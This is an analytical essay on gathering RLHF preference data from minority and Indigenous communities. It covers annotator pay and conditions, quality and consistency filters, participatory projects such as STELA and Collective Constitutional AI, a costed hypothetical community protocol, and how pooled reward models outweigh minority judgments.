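In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried another change to the task. They asked 30 Prolific workers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement. The workers then marked the passages that had influenced them, tagged parts of their identity that seemed relevant, and explained the connection. The researchers call this "reflexive annotating", meaning that people examine how their position shapes a judgment as they make it. Five of the workers later gave interviews.

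The workers gave reasons that a fixed profile would have missed. One woman drew on her gender to judge the job advertisement and on her ethnicity to judge the skincare one. Another first rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilinguals. But the exercise could be painful. One man found it emotional to recall his childhood, and some workers wrote only a word or two, perhaps because they didn't want to reveal more.

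The study had no comparison group and did not train a model, so it cannot show that reflection produces better preference data. Its workers also reflected alone. If an annotator wrote "as a member of this community, I think the words are private", that wouldn't establish that the community agrees or that she may speak for it.

### Pay and working conditions

With hourly pay, annotators earn a definite return whether or not the model succeeds, and the money doesn't pass through a council. Meta's vendor paid unusually well for Community Alignment. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, puts average pay for data work in Brazil at under $2 an hour, so even the vendor's lowest rate was at least 14 times as high.

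Payment by the hour or task also treats the contribution as sold, so neither the worker nor the people who kept her language alive have any further claim on what the data earns. Kirk and colleagues concede that participation in projects like theirs remains "thin", because the people who supply feedback don't usually share in the profits. A separate payment to a community body could supplement the wage but shouldn't replace it, since the annotator did the work.

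The vendor for Community Alignment set pay rates by country and level of education. A graduate would presumably earn more than an elder who had left school at 12, even if the elder were one of the few people able to judge the answer. Paying for community knowledge would require a different scale, which the community is better placed than a vendor to set.

Vendors of preference data often keep control over how it is used after they sell it. *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, an undated Interconnects account by Nathan Lambert, describes how he bought such data for the AI company Hugging Face during the early race to reproduce ChatGPT. Hugging Face did not fully know the workers' conditions or pay, and asked for annotators in the United States to limit any harm. Lambert compared the vendors to a sandwich shop that decides whether a customer may eat the sandwich.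 If a buyer must negotiate permission to share the data, an annotator's community has even less chance of setting terms.

Working conditions elsewhere in the industry make bargaining difficult. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) reports research that found at least 30 intermediary companies supplying data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. In April 2026 one of them, Sama, announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta gave notice that it would end its engagement there. Workers linked the decision to Swedish journalists' reporting on intimate recordings from Meta's smart glasses. They said Meta cited only compliance with Kenyan employment law.

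Better-paid specialists have some of the same problems. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert working for a leading AI lab says the client sharply cut the time allowed per task. Workers who exceeded the limit lost their pay for that task, and the project's workforce tripled, so they had to compete for tasks. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists low wages, unpaid training and unclear evaluation standards among the complaints of data workers in the United States. Workers under such pressure can hardly stop to consult an elder about a doubtful prompt.

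Many workers are also forbidden to talk about the work. Dias found that platforms often hide the client's name and require a non-disclosure agreement before a task begins. Workers for Appen, a large data-work company, unknowingly helped a secret American military unit. Workers who do not know whom they are working for cannot give informed consent as individuals, and a community council would have nothing to examine.

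Data workers have begun to organise. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports on Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns against low pay. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project, 19 workers from countries including Venezuela, Syria and Germany have studied conditions in their own workplaces with their colleagues. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that an initiative called Data Workers United started in late November 2026 to connect such groups across borders. It is considering a world congress in autumn 2027.

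International labour law is also starting to cover this work. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted Convention No. 193 on work through digital platforms by 406 votes to 8. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) notes that it applies to both employees and the self-employed. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), it covers data labelling and protects the right to organise and bargain collectively. The convention also lets workers ask for a written explanation and human review when they lose their pay or their account because of an automated decision.

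Under the convention, an annotator whom a platform automatically removed for disagreeing with the majority could explain the norm behind her answers. But governments must first ratify it and write it into national law. The United States and New Zealand voted against it, so American and Māori annotators are unlikely to benefit soon.

A workers' association can negotiate over wages and dismissals, but it can't replace a community body, because its members come from many peoples and have no authority over any one people's ceremonies. Still, both have an interest in ending secrecy, since annotators who are allowed to discuss their work can consult both a union and an elder.

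### Quality checks

Some people click through annotation tasks without reading them, so Meta had good reason to check its annotators' work. During training, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a science essay, the other answers might be about a recipe or a cruise. The project removed anyone who failed two or more tests. These tests measure whether people are reading, so careful annotators can pass them whatever their values.

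The checks on written reasons carry more risk for communities. Meta's auditors and the vendor's managers rated a sample of explanations as high, medium or low quality, and the project removed people who repeatedly wrote poor ones. In all, it removed more than 350 annotators for failing several quality or performance checks. Zhang and colleagues don't break this figure down by community, so it is unclear whether any group lost more members than others.

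An annotator's reason can look poor because it depends on shared knowledge. In one of Arzberger and colleagues' interviews, a woman said she thought it was obvious that a passage was good, so she hadn't written it down. An annotator who rejects a chant as "not for guests" may have explained herself fully by her community's standards, but an auditor in another country could reasonably call her explanation vague.

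Language requirements make this worse. Meta's task instructions were in English, and annotators had to write their reasons in English so that the vendor could audit them. This made the checks uniform across five countries, but it excluded people who didn't know enough English and forced others to explain their judgments in a second language. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not represent people who don't speak English. Arzberger and colleagues likewise excluded two people who had answered in Spanish, whose responses the researchers couldn't interpret reliably.

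Checks for agreement, such as OpenAI's hiring tests for InstructGPT, can remove people for following their community's norms. Checks for consistency are fairer because they compare an annotator's ratings with each other. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked consistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They counted two ratings of similar items as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. The typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs of similar items, and the typical PluriHarms annotator on 37%. One person rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

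Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. More consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the filter made the dataset stricter rather than only removing random errors. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this would make a better reward model. Either way, a filter can change the content of a dataset as much as a rating instruction can, so a community that controls collection should also have a say over filters.

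Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographics and politics explained almost none of their inconsistency, although small effects remain possible. A consistency filter would therefore probably not single out one community. An annotator who always takes "harmful" to mean "forbidden to outsiders" will pass, even if everyone else takes it to mean "dangerous". The filter can't detect this difference, so researchers would have to ask her what she means by the word.

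A consistency check can also wrongly flag an annotator for following her community's rule. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find prompts with similar meanings. Such software might pair two prompts about a ceremony, although one concerns a part that guests may attend and the other a part they may not. An annotator who approved one answer and rejected the other would be applying the rule correctly. Speakers who know the custom should therefore choose or review the test pairs.

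### Answers written by AI

Some annotators now use chatbots to write their answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in part of the survey itself. An earlier study they cite found that 34% of Prolific participants admitted using AI to answer open-ended questions.

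An AI-written reason is worse for a small community than a missing one. A chatbot with little information about the mourning ceremony will still produce a fluent explanation, and a developer may train on it as though it were a member's knowledge. Three respondents thought the problem was particularly harmful for languages with little data. A reviewer who doesn't speak the language would have trouble spotting the error.

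Current methods of detecting AI use are poor. The 44 researchers relied most often on an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast completion. Thirty-nine percent had rejected workers' submissions, and 16% had withheld payment. False accusations are especially likely when annotators must write in a second language. A Hindi speaker who uses a chatbot to translate her own reason into English may produce the same polished prose as someone who never read the answers. Meta removed annotators it suspected of using AI, although its requirement to write in English gave some of them an honest reason to use it.

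Developers could reduce the problem by letting people record spoken reasons in their own language and having speakers of that language review them. One researcher in the survey preferred a smaller in-house group with random checks of its responses. A community body could run such a group, but it would have to protect the recordings carefully, because people are much easier to identify from their voices than from their ratings.

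### What crowdsourcing does well

Crowdsourcing is fast and reaches many people. Meta collected all its comparisons in two rounds totaling about six and a half weeks, and PRISM took one month. Speed matters to communities as well as companies, because a model that performs badly in a community's language may already be giving people medical or legal advice.

Anonymous work can also make people more candid. One worker in Arzberger and colleagues' study said that she or he felt much more comfortable sharing personal details while sitting alone at a computer. Another was uneasy until she learned that Prolific wouldn't pass on her data. PRISM participants talked to models about abortion, religion and gender identity, and some might have avoided these subjects in front of a panel of neighbours.

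Privacy gives members some freedom from local pressure. A young man who disagrees with his elders about marriage can say so without losing their goodwill. The Meta survey gives some support to this concern about dissent, since answers to the same everyday prompts varied widely within each country but little between countries. The survey compared countries rather than communities, and its prompts weren't about ceremonies, but a leader's account of what everyone thinks may be as misleading as a company's.

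Workers value the flexibility and accessibility of work on ordinary platforms, according to the Communications Workers of America report. Collective projects that depend on meetings can exclude people such as a carer in a remote village, who may prefer an hour of paid annotation at night to an unpaid afternoon meeting.

These advantages matter less when the task draws on knowledge that a community holds in common. Candour about the mourning ceremony is of little use if the annotator has no right to disclose the chant, and collecting 10,000 such judgments quickly would only spread the chant further.

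### Pseudonyms held by a community body

A community could keep much of this privacy and still find its data if a trusted body held the annotators' identities. The body might be a language board, a clinic's records office or an outside trustee. It would give each annotator a random code and keep the list matching codes to names. The developer would receive the rankings, the codes and a label for the agreement that covers them. The body would not see anyone's answers.

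If the council withdrew its permission, the developer could find all the rankings under that label. If one member withdrew, the body could send the developer her code without revealing her name. It could also tell the developer how many annotators came from each broad group. Splitting 60 annotators by two genders and two age bands would leave about 15 people in each group if they were evenly spread. To compare the groups' answers without seeing individual profiles, the developer could ask an independent analyst to combine the two sets of records and return only totals.

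This arrangement separates names from answers, but several things could link them again. If the developer published the rankings with the original codes, anyone with access to the list could look up a neighbour's answers, so a public version would need new codes or none. Payment records can also connect a person to a code. In a small community, the person who keeps the list may be related to a councillor. The community could require two people from different organisations to unlock the list, or place it with a trustee elsewhere.

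Neither Community Alignment nor PRISM used such a body, so their results cannot show whether people would trust one with their names or answer as freely. The body would add staff costs and some delay, though less than discussing every ranking in full would. Annotators could still judge privately, so the body could be combined with consultation on restricted subjects and with deliberation, in which people discuss their judgments.

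Some people will still want to keep their participation secret from the body itself. A woman who rates advice on domestic violence may fear the consequences if anyone in her community learns that she took part, even if nobody there can read her answers. She may be safer in a project that is open to everyone and does not recruit by community or label her answers with her community's name.

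## Feedback collected with communities

Annotators on crowdsourcing platforms usually work alone and answer questions that someone else has written. Researchers have tried giving people a larger role. Participants have discussed chatbot answers in small groups, proposed and voted on rules, named the qualities a test should measure, and screened recordings before a company received them.

### Rules from discussion and voting

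Between December 2022 and March 2023, Google DeepMind held eight online focus groups with people from four historically marginalised groups in the United States. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal et al., 2024) reports that 44 people took part: 12 women, 12 Southeast Asians, 11 African Americans and nine Latino people. Each of the four groups met separately, in sessions of four to six people. Participants earned $75 an hour, or $150 in all.

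Experts on identity-based harms suggested themes, a language model generated hundreds of conversations about each one, and the researchers selected between six and ten conversations for each session. They chose ones that seemed neither harmless nor plainly toxic, so that participants would have something to argue about. Participants rated each conversation beforehand, discussed it with the group, and then rated it again without seeing one another's scores. In the first of each group's two sessions, the moderator also asked what was missing from the examples. The researchers used the replies to prepare the second session, so participants could adjust the agenda, although they had not set it.

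One conversation was about a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia who wanted a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot replied that someone with five years in the industry no longer counted as underprivileged. A participant thought it should have admitted that it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could. Two researchers turned remarks like this into 38 rules, and outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

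Bergman and colleagues then compared the participants' rules with published rules for Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's own Sparrow. Preventing harmful content accounted for 30% to 73% of the developers' rules but 11% of the participants'. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the participants' rules, 4% of Sparrow's, and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Participants also wanted the AI to link to sources and express less certainty about complicated social questions.

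The comparison depends on the researchers' own categories and examples. Human rights appeared in Claude's rules but never came up in the focus groups, perhaps because the conversations were about offensive speech. The groups were also very broad. "Southeast Asian" covers people with dozens of languages and several religions, and everyone had to speak fluent English. A vendor recruited the participants, who used two letters instead of their names, so nobody spoke for an organisation. The focus groups are good evidence of what some people in each category think, but they didn't give anyone authority to act on a community's behalf.

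Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used voting to reach far more people. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults helped write a constitution for a language model. The sample was meant to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. It was not balanced by race, because the survey company did not track race, and it left out people who had never heard of generative AI.

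Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on 30 statements before they could write one. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, including one about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities. The exercise produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they dropped a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because a written principle can't give a model the means to do so.

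To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers did not simply count votes. The software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 99% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group agree with a statement. About 85% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.59, below the cut-off of about 0.72. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution.

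*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, which is a little unfair because a large minority could block a statement. But this protected only groups that the software detected from voting patterns. Members of a small Indigenous people would probably have been split between the two opinion groups, and a statement could have scored well even if all of them had voted against it.

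Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own. The public model showed less bias across nine social categories and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. It tended to reframe contentious subjects in positive terms where the other model refused. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed the public's principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The lower bias is encouraging, but it doesn't show that participants got the behaviour they voted for.

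### Choosing what to measure

Annotators can record only what a rating form asks about. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tried asking participants to name the qualities to be rated instead of listing them on the form in advance.

They recruited 11 American students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 15 professionals from India, and paid them $17 an hour. Both groups tested a chatbot meant to help Indian secondary-school pupils with history. Participants first practised the method on an unrelated subject, so that the examples wouldn't influence them. They then talked to the chatbot about whatever they liked, labelled its answers in their own words, and grouped the labels. Finally, the six students and 12 professionals who could attend met to agree on a list.

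The students all labelled the same short account of Thanksgiving. Some called it "factual" or "dry", and others called it "racially biased" or an "American viewpoint". The students and the Indian group both used the word "bias" often, but the Indian group mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the students were thinking of slavery and the treatment of Native Americans, so a developer who only counted the word would have concluded that the groups agreed.

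The students ended up with six qualities and the Indian group with 11. The Indian list included whether an answer follows a particular school of historical thought and whether the chatbot detects false premises in questions. Standard alignment datasets seldom cover either. Some of the Indian participants said they had run out of time to reach agreement, and technical problems had shortened their meeting. Soni and colleagues state that the groups were not representative and that the lists are not evidence of any community's preferences. The researchers also chose the application, a history chatbot, themselves. The pilot shows that people can name their own criteria after some training, but nobody has yet used those criteria to train a model.

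Samiksha, a project in India, relied on local organisations to decide what to test and then paid speakers of local languages to do the testing. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project evaluated health advice from chatbots between June and August 2025. It was run by Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project, and Karya, which provides paid digital work to people with few other opportunities.

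The researchers first interviewed representatives of five health organisations, most of which had already run their own chatbots, and changed the design as a result. The organisations explained that women may find it easier to ask a chatbot about sex or contraception than to ask a relative, so the researchers kept reproductive health on the list of topics and let workers skip any of them. The organisations also wanted chatbots to take account of a patient's family and to sound reassuring without giving orders. But they disagreed on some points, with one favouring a slightly optimistic answer that would get the patient to a clinic and another wanting complete facts with references.

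Fifteen workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Many were about families as much as medicine. One worker asked what to do when older women at home recommend breastfeeding immediately after birth but the hospital prevents it. Another asked whether a friend was right that women who often wear jeans are less likely to have children. A translated American medical exam probably wouldn't include either question.

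In the last stage, 23 workers judged the answers of three models. They rated each answer for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and chose which of two answers they preferred. They explained their choices in voice notes, so they did not have to write in English. They earned 10 rupees for each question they wrote and 20 rupees, or about 23 US cents, for each judgment.

The researchers also used two AI models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, as judges. Both gave almost everything high marks, and their scores correlated only weakly with the workers' (about 0.13) and more strongly with each other's (about 0.40). The low correlation with the workers is partly a result of the AI judges' narrow range of scores, and some of the variation among the workers must be noise. The AI judges could usually tell which model was the weakest. But while the workers and Sarvam-M preferred Qwen3 overall, GPT-4o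 preferred Sarvam-M, so a developer that replaced these workers with GPT-4o would have picked a different winner.

The workers were younger and better educated than many patients. The 15 who wrote the questions were between 19 and 36, and 14 had studied at university. Because they were not doctors, they found accuracy hard to judge. Example questions also influenced what they wrote. After seeing one about snakebite, several wrote about rat bites. The health organisations warned that they could not substitute for patients. They gave their time without pay, though Hamna and colleagues plan to compensate them as the project grows.

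### Conditions on language data

Two other projects collected language rather than judgments about chatbots, but similar rules could apply to rankings. In *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) argue that technologists tend to treat a language as data, separate from the people who speak and look after it. Collecting the data can then repeat older forms of exploitation, even if the aim is to include more languages.

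Google and the University of Western Australia are working on speech technology for Aboriginal English, a variety that about 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak and that speech recognition handles badly. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro et al., 2025) explains that the team asked Aboriginal scholars to join an advisory committee before it had secured any funding. AIATSIS, the national institute whose research code requires community consent, wrote a letter of support for the university's ethics review.

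The committee influenced what the project would collect. Glenys Collard, a Nyungar researcher on the project, had previously recorded people "yarning", an Indigenous form of conversation and storytelling with no set questions. Those recordings included accounts of dispossession and suicide and remain closed to outsiders. Because Google would use the new recordings, the team decided against open-ended yarning. An Indigenous-owned company wrote prompts about general subjects, and speakers could record themselves at home. Under the plan, Collard and other Indigenous researchers check every recording and transcript for stories of specific people, restricted knowledge or trauma, and erase what they find before anyone else receives the data.

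The same order of work would suit rankings. Community members could screen the prompts, the model's answers and the annotators' reasons before the developer received them. Screening them afterwards would be much less useful, because the developer would already have a copy.

The contract is weaker than the screening because it leaves open how far Australian protocols should apply. The university negotiated a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, which Google signed in November 2023, but the clause only commits the parties to work together to agree on this. The team expects the finished collection to be openly available, though the committee also advises on whether it will be. Google pays for the work and chose its goal, and Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that this prevented Indigenous people from having full control.

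People use the African Languages Lab's All Voices app to translate text and record speech in African languages. *The African Languages Lab* (Issaka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that contributors may withdraw their consent at any time. Few annotators have this right. The lab's agreements with some communities also prevent it from releasing those communities' data to everyone. Researchers have to apply for access, and the lab considers their purpose and institution.

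But contributors consent to open-source distribution at the same time, and the lab can't recall copies that others have downloaded. The right to withdraw protects contributors much more when their data stays under managed access. The right also covers only part of the collection's 19 billion tokens of text in 40 languages, because much of the text came from existing public datasets whose original writers never used the app. For preference data, the most useful lesson is probably to request the two permissions separately, so that an annotator can accept training under managed access and refuse publication.

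### Consultation and control

The six projects differ most in who wrote the questions and who screened the data, and much less in who could stop the work.

| Project | Who set the agenda | Who could refuse | Who was paid | Who kept the data | Did a deployed model change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | DeepMind, with expert advice and some additions by participants | Individuals | Participants, $75 an hour | The researchers | No change reported |
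| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project; participants added statements | Individuals | Participants came through a survey company | The researchers, who published anonymised votes | Anthropic adopted one principle |
| CALMA | Researchers chose the use; participants chose the criteria | Individuals | Participants, $17 an hour | The researchers | No |
| Samiksha | Researchers, guided by five health organisations | Individuals and each organisation, for its own part | Workers, by the task; organisations unpaid | The project partners | No; it tested existing models |
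| Aboriginal English | Google set the goal; Indigenous advisers and staff shaped the collection | Individuals; Indigenous staff can erase material | Speakers and Indigenous staff | The university team screens it, then Google uses it | Planned for Google's speech recognition |
| African Languages Lab | The lab | Individuals, at any time; some communities can restrict release | Contributors volunteer | The lab | It trained its own translation models |

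No community in the table could have stopped a whole project by refusing. Peter and Devlin classed STELA and Collective Constitutional AI, among other projects, as consultative, and the same description fits CALMA and Samiksha. The Aboriginal English project goes beyond consultation on the data, since Indigenous staff can remove material, but not on the technology.

The aftermath of the Anthropic vote shows how little a consultation can bind a company. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and Anthropic did use the public constitution to train an experimental model. But according to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic adopted only one publicly voted principle in its later models, despite acknowledging that the public's constitution overlapped little with its own. That principle, added for Claude 3 in 2024, encouraged respect for disability rights. In January 2026, Anthropic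 published a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff. It is unclear whether the 2023 vote influenced it.

In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It revised some passages where the two differed. OpenAI decided which revisions to make, and the people it surveyed took part as individuals.

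Critics use the term "participation-washing" for projects that look inclusive but do not change who holds power. Peter and Devlin describe it as a company using the appearance of inclusion to obtain cheap or free annotation while denying communities any real influence over the system. They also cite the argument that public participation can lend a large company political legitimacy. On this view, a consultation that changes nothing may be worse than none, because the company can later point to it when people complain.

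There is some evidence that companies involve people for different reasons than ethicists recommend. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, reviewed 56 guidance documents, which recommend participation partly to redistribute power. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten, and found that companies mostly involved outsiders to improve the product for customers or to comply with rules. The survey was not a random sample, and few respondents are likely to work on preference data, but the finding is consistent with the table.

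The charge doesn't apply equally to every consultation. Soni and colleagues state clearly that their lists represent no community. STELA paid participants well and aimed to learn what they thought. A developer that wants to know whether people like links to sources doesn't need to give anyone a veto, because no community owns the answer. Peter and Devlin themselves don't think full community ownership is always best. For example, they would keep some central oversight of a chatbot that advises voters, so that each party couldn't build its own. Consultation becomes misleading when a company announces that a community has approved something, or when the judgments draw on knowledge that the community had a right to withhold.

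In a stronger arrangement, a community would commission and own its preference data and decide which developers may use it. There appears to be no public example of this. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, controls its own speech recordings, but those are not judgments about model outputs. Samiksha's workers did produce such judgments, including choices between two answers, but the research partners commissioned the work. Peter and Devlin offer a thought experiment in which communities train small add-ons for a shared model to control how video-game characters portray them, then license the add-ons to studios.

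Part of the reason may be that preference data has few uses beyond training and testing models. A community can play its recordings in schools or archive them, but if it paid for a file of rankings, it would need a developer who wanted to use the file or a model of its own.

### An illustrative protocol

The following project is hypothetical, and all its prices and durations are assumptions. It continues the earlier example of the developer that wants 6,000 rankings from speakers of a language with only 2,000 speakers. The rankings cover everyday letters, family advice and mourning customs.

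In the first three months, the developer approaches the council and the families with custody of the mourning customs to seek an agreement. Eight councillors and six family representatives each spend ten hours studying sample prompts and questioning the developer, and 40 people attend a two-hour public meeting. A lawyer chosen by the council advises it on the contract. The developer pays for this time whatever the council decides, so that nobody loses money by refusing. Suppose the families forbid any prompt that might elicit the chant but allow questions about how guests should behave.

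In month 4, the design stage, six speakers spend 20 hours each writing the prompts and instructions. As in CALMA, they choose the qualities that annotators will judge. They decide to ask which answer the annotator prefers and, separately, which answer the community's rules allow. Annotators can also reply that they would need to ask someone.

In month 5, a coordinator who lives in the community recruits 60 adults, including older people who need help with the software. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (Dev, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used local coordinators in four regions of India and obtained 655 usable surveys, so the role can also work on a larger scale. Each annotator decides separately whether their feedback may be used to train models and whether it may be published. An outside trustee replaces their names with codes, and everyone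 gets two hours of training.

In months 6 and 7, each person ranks 100 pairs in private, spending five minutes on each and recording their reasons aloud in the language. Suppose annotators mark 300 of the 6,000 pairs as ones they would need to ask about. A panel of six, including members of the families, discusses each of these for five minutes without knowing who ranked it. The dataset includes both the panel's decision and the private ranking.

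In month 8, two speakers screen the data, spending 50 hours each removing restricted knowledge and details that would identify someone. The developer receives the data only after this screening. The community keeps the original.

In month 9, the developer trains a test model on 5,400 of the rankings and checks it against the other 600. At a second public meeting, 40 people compare answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. The council then decides whether the developer may release the model under the terms they agreed on.

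The table below compares this with an ordinary crowdsourced batch. Community members and annotators earn $30 an hour in both.

| Work | Community project | Crowdsourced batch |
|---|---|---|
| Council, families and first public meeting | 220 hours, $6,600 | None |
| Writing prompts and instructions | 120 hours, $3,600 | Developer's own staff |
| Training 60 annotators | 120 hours, $3,600 | 60 hours, $1,800 |
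| Ranking 6,000 pairs | 500 hours, $15,000 | 500 hours, $15,000 |
| Discussing 300 doubtful pairs | 150 hours, $4,500 | None |
| Screening or quality checks | 100 hours, $3,000 | 100 hours, $3,000 |
| Second public meeting | 80 hours, $2,400 | None |
| Coordinator, or vendor's 25% fee | 300 hours, $12,000 | $4,950 |
| Lawyer for the council | 40 hours, $8,000 | None |
| Trustee for annotators' names | 40 hours, $2,000 | None |
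| Travel, rooms and interpreting | $5,000 | None |
| **Total** | **1,670 hours, $65,700** | **660 hours, $24,750** |
| **Cost per ranking** | **$10.95** | **$4.13** |
| **Duration** | **About nine months** | **About six weeks** |

The community project costs about 2.7 times as much as the crowdsourced one. If everyone on the $30 rate earned STELA's $75 an hour instead, the totals would be roughly $124,000 and $62,000, and the ratio would fall to two. Neither total includes the developer's staff or any fee to the community for the use of its data, and that fee could easily be the largest item. The crowdsourced figure also depends on a vendor finding 60 speakers, or 3% of everyone who knows the language, and it might not find even ten.

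For a large developer, the extra $41,000 is modest, at about 8% of the $500,000 that Lambert gives as the price of one of the smaller annotation contracts. A second batch under the same agreement would cost about $51,000, because the council wouldn't need the first round of meetings or the lawyer again. The nine months are a greater obstacle than the money, and a developer that works with 100 such communities would need a separate agreement with each.

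In return, the developer would know which 300 pairs its annotators did not feel entitled to decide. A crowdsourced batch would include answers to those pairs too, but the developer could not tell them apart from the other 5,700 from the file.

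## What happens to minority judgments when they are pooled

Suppose the community agrees to the project, and its 6,000 rankings join 194,000 comparisons from other annotators. The community has influenced the prompts, the instructions and the screening, but it supplies only 3% of the training data. Its effect on the model then depends on how the developer pools the judgments.

### The arithmetic of pooling

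Imagine that members of this community avoid saying the name of someone who has recently died. A user asks for help with a condolence message. Answer A uses the dead person's name and answer B leaves it out. Other annotators find the name comforting and prefer A with a probability of 0.7, while members prefer A with a probability of only 0.1. If both groups judge such pairs in proportion to their share of the data, the pooled preference for A is:

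0.97 × 0.7 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.682

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model trained on mixed data approaches an average that weights each group by its share of the comparisons.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the other annotators' judgments alone would put A's score ahead of B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, while the community's alone would put B ahead by 2.20. When the judgments are pooled, A still leads by ln(0.682/0.318), or 0.76. If s is the community's share of the data, the fraction of pooled judgments favoring A is 0.7 − 0.6s, which falls below 0.5 only when s is more than one third. With 6,000 rankings from the community, B would therefore win only if everyone else contributed fewer than 12,000.

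Later training can magnify A's lead, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, and the penalty for drifting from it is set to a strength of 0.1. At the theoretical optimum, the trained model would write A about 2,000 times as often as B, even though 32% of comparisons favoured B. Real training may stop well short of this optimum.

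Keeping only the majority's choice on each pair makes things worse for the community. If five annotators drawn at random from the same pool vote on each pair, the majority chooses A about 81% of the time, and A's lead in the reward model rises to 1.47.

The community does better if the reward model can distinguish the community's prompts from other people's. When only members judge prompts in their own language, nobody outvotes them there, and the reward model can learn to score those answers differently. The arithmetic above applies to prompts that look the same whoever writes them, such as a request in English for a condolence message. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that even when every annotator prefers one answer to another, a reward model with a restricted form can rank the two the other way, because it has to fit all the other comparisons with the same parameters.

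### Evidence of lost judgments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested pooling on two groups of annotators with different preferences, all simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. This fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large as the second and to 42% when it was ten times as large, which is worse than guessing.

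*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the outputs of existing reward models with opinions from different sociodemographic groups and found that the models consistently matched some groups better than others. The study doesn't establish that pooling is the cause, since the underlying language models could have the same bias.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a dataset keeps only one winning answer per prompt. Twenty Malaysians from Malay, Chinese, Indian and Indigenous backgrounds marked answers as acceptable or not, with three answers and three judges for each of 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more answers were each accepted by at least two judges, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that also had majority support. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Some people would say 1957, when Malaya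 became independent, and others 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-supported answer, so the 79% figure mainly shows that people often find several answers acceptable. It doesn't show that the discarded answers belonged to particular communities, although some participants' written reasons refer to local culture and language. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model, which would normally give a runner-up a lower score without discarding it.

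If annotators must choose one of two answers, the data will always show a preference, even when they would have accepted both. Recruiting more varied annotators doesn't solve this, because the problem comes from the format of the task.

### Separate reward models

A developer can instead label each annotator's group, train a separate reward model on each group's comparisons, and score answers with the appropriate model. The community's reward model would then put B ahead by 2.20 whatever other annotators thought. A small community may have too few comparisons to train a reward model from scratch, so *PAFO* (2026) trains on everybody's data first and then on the minority's alone.

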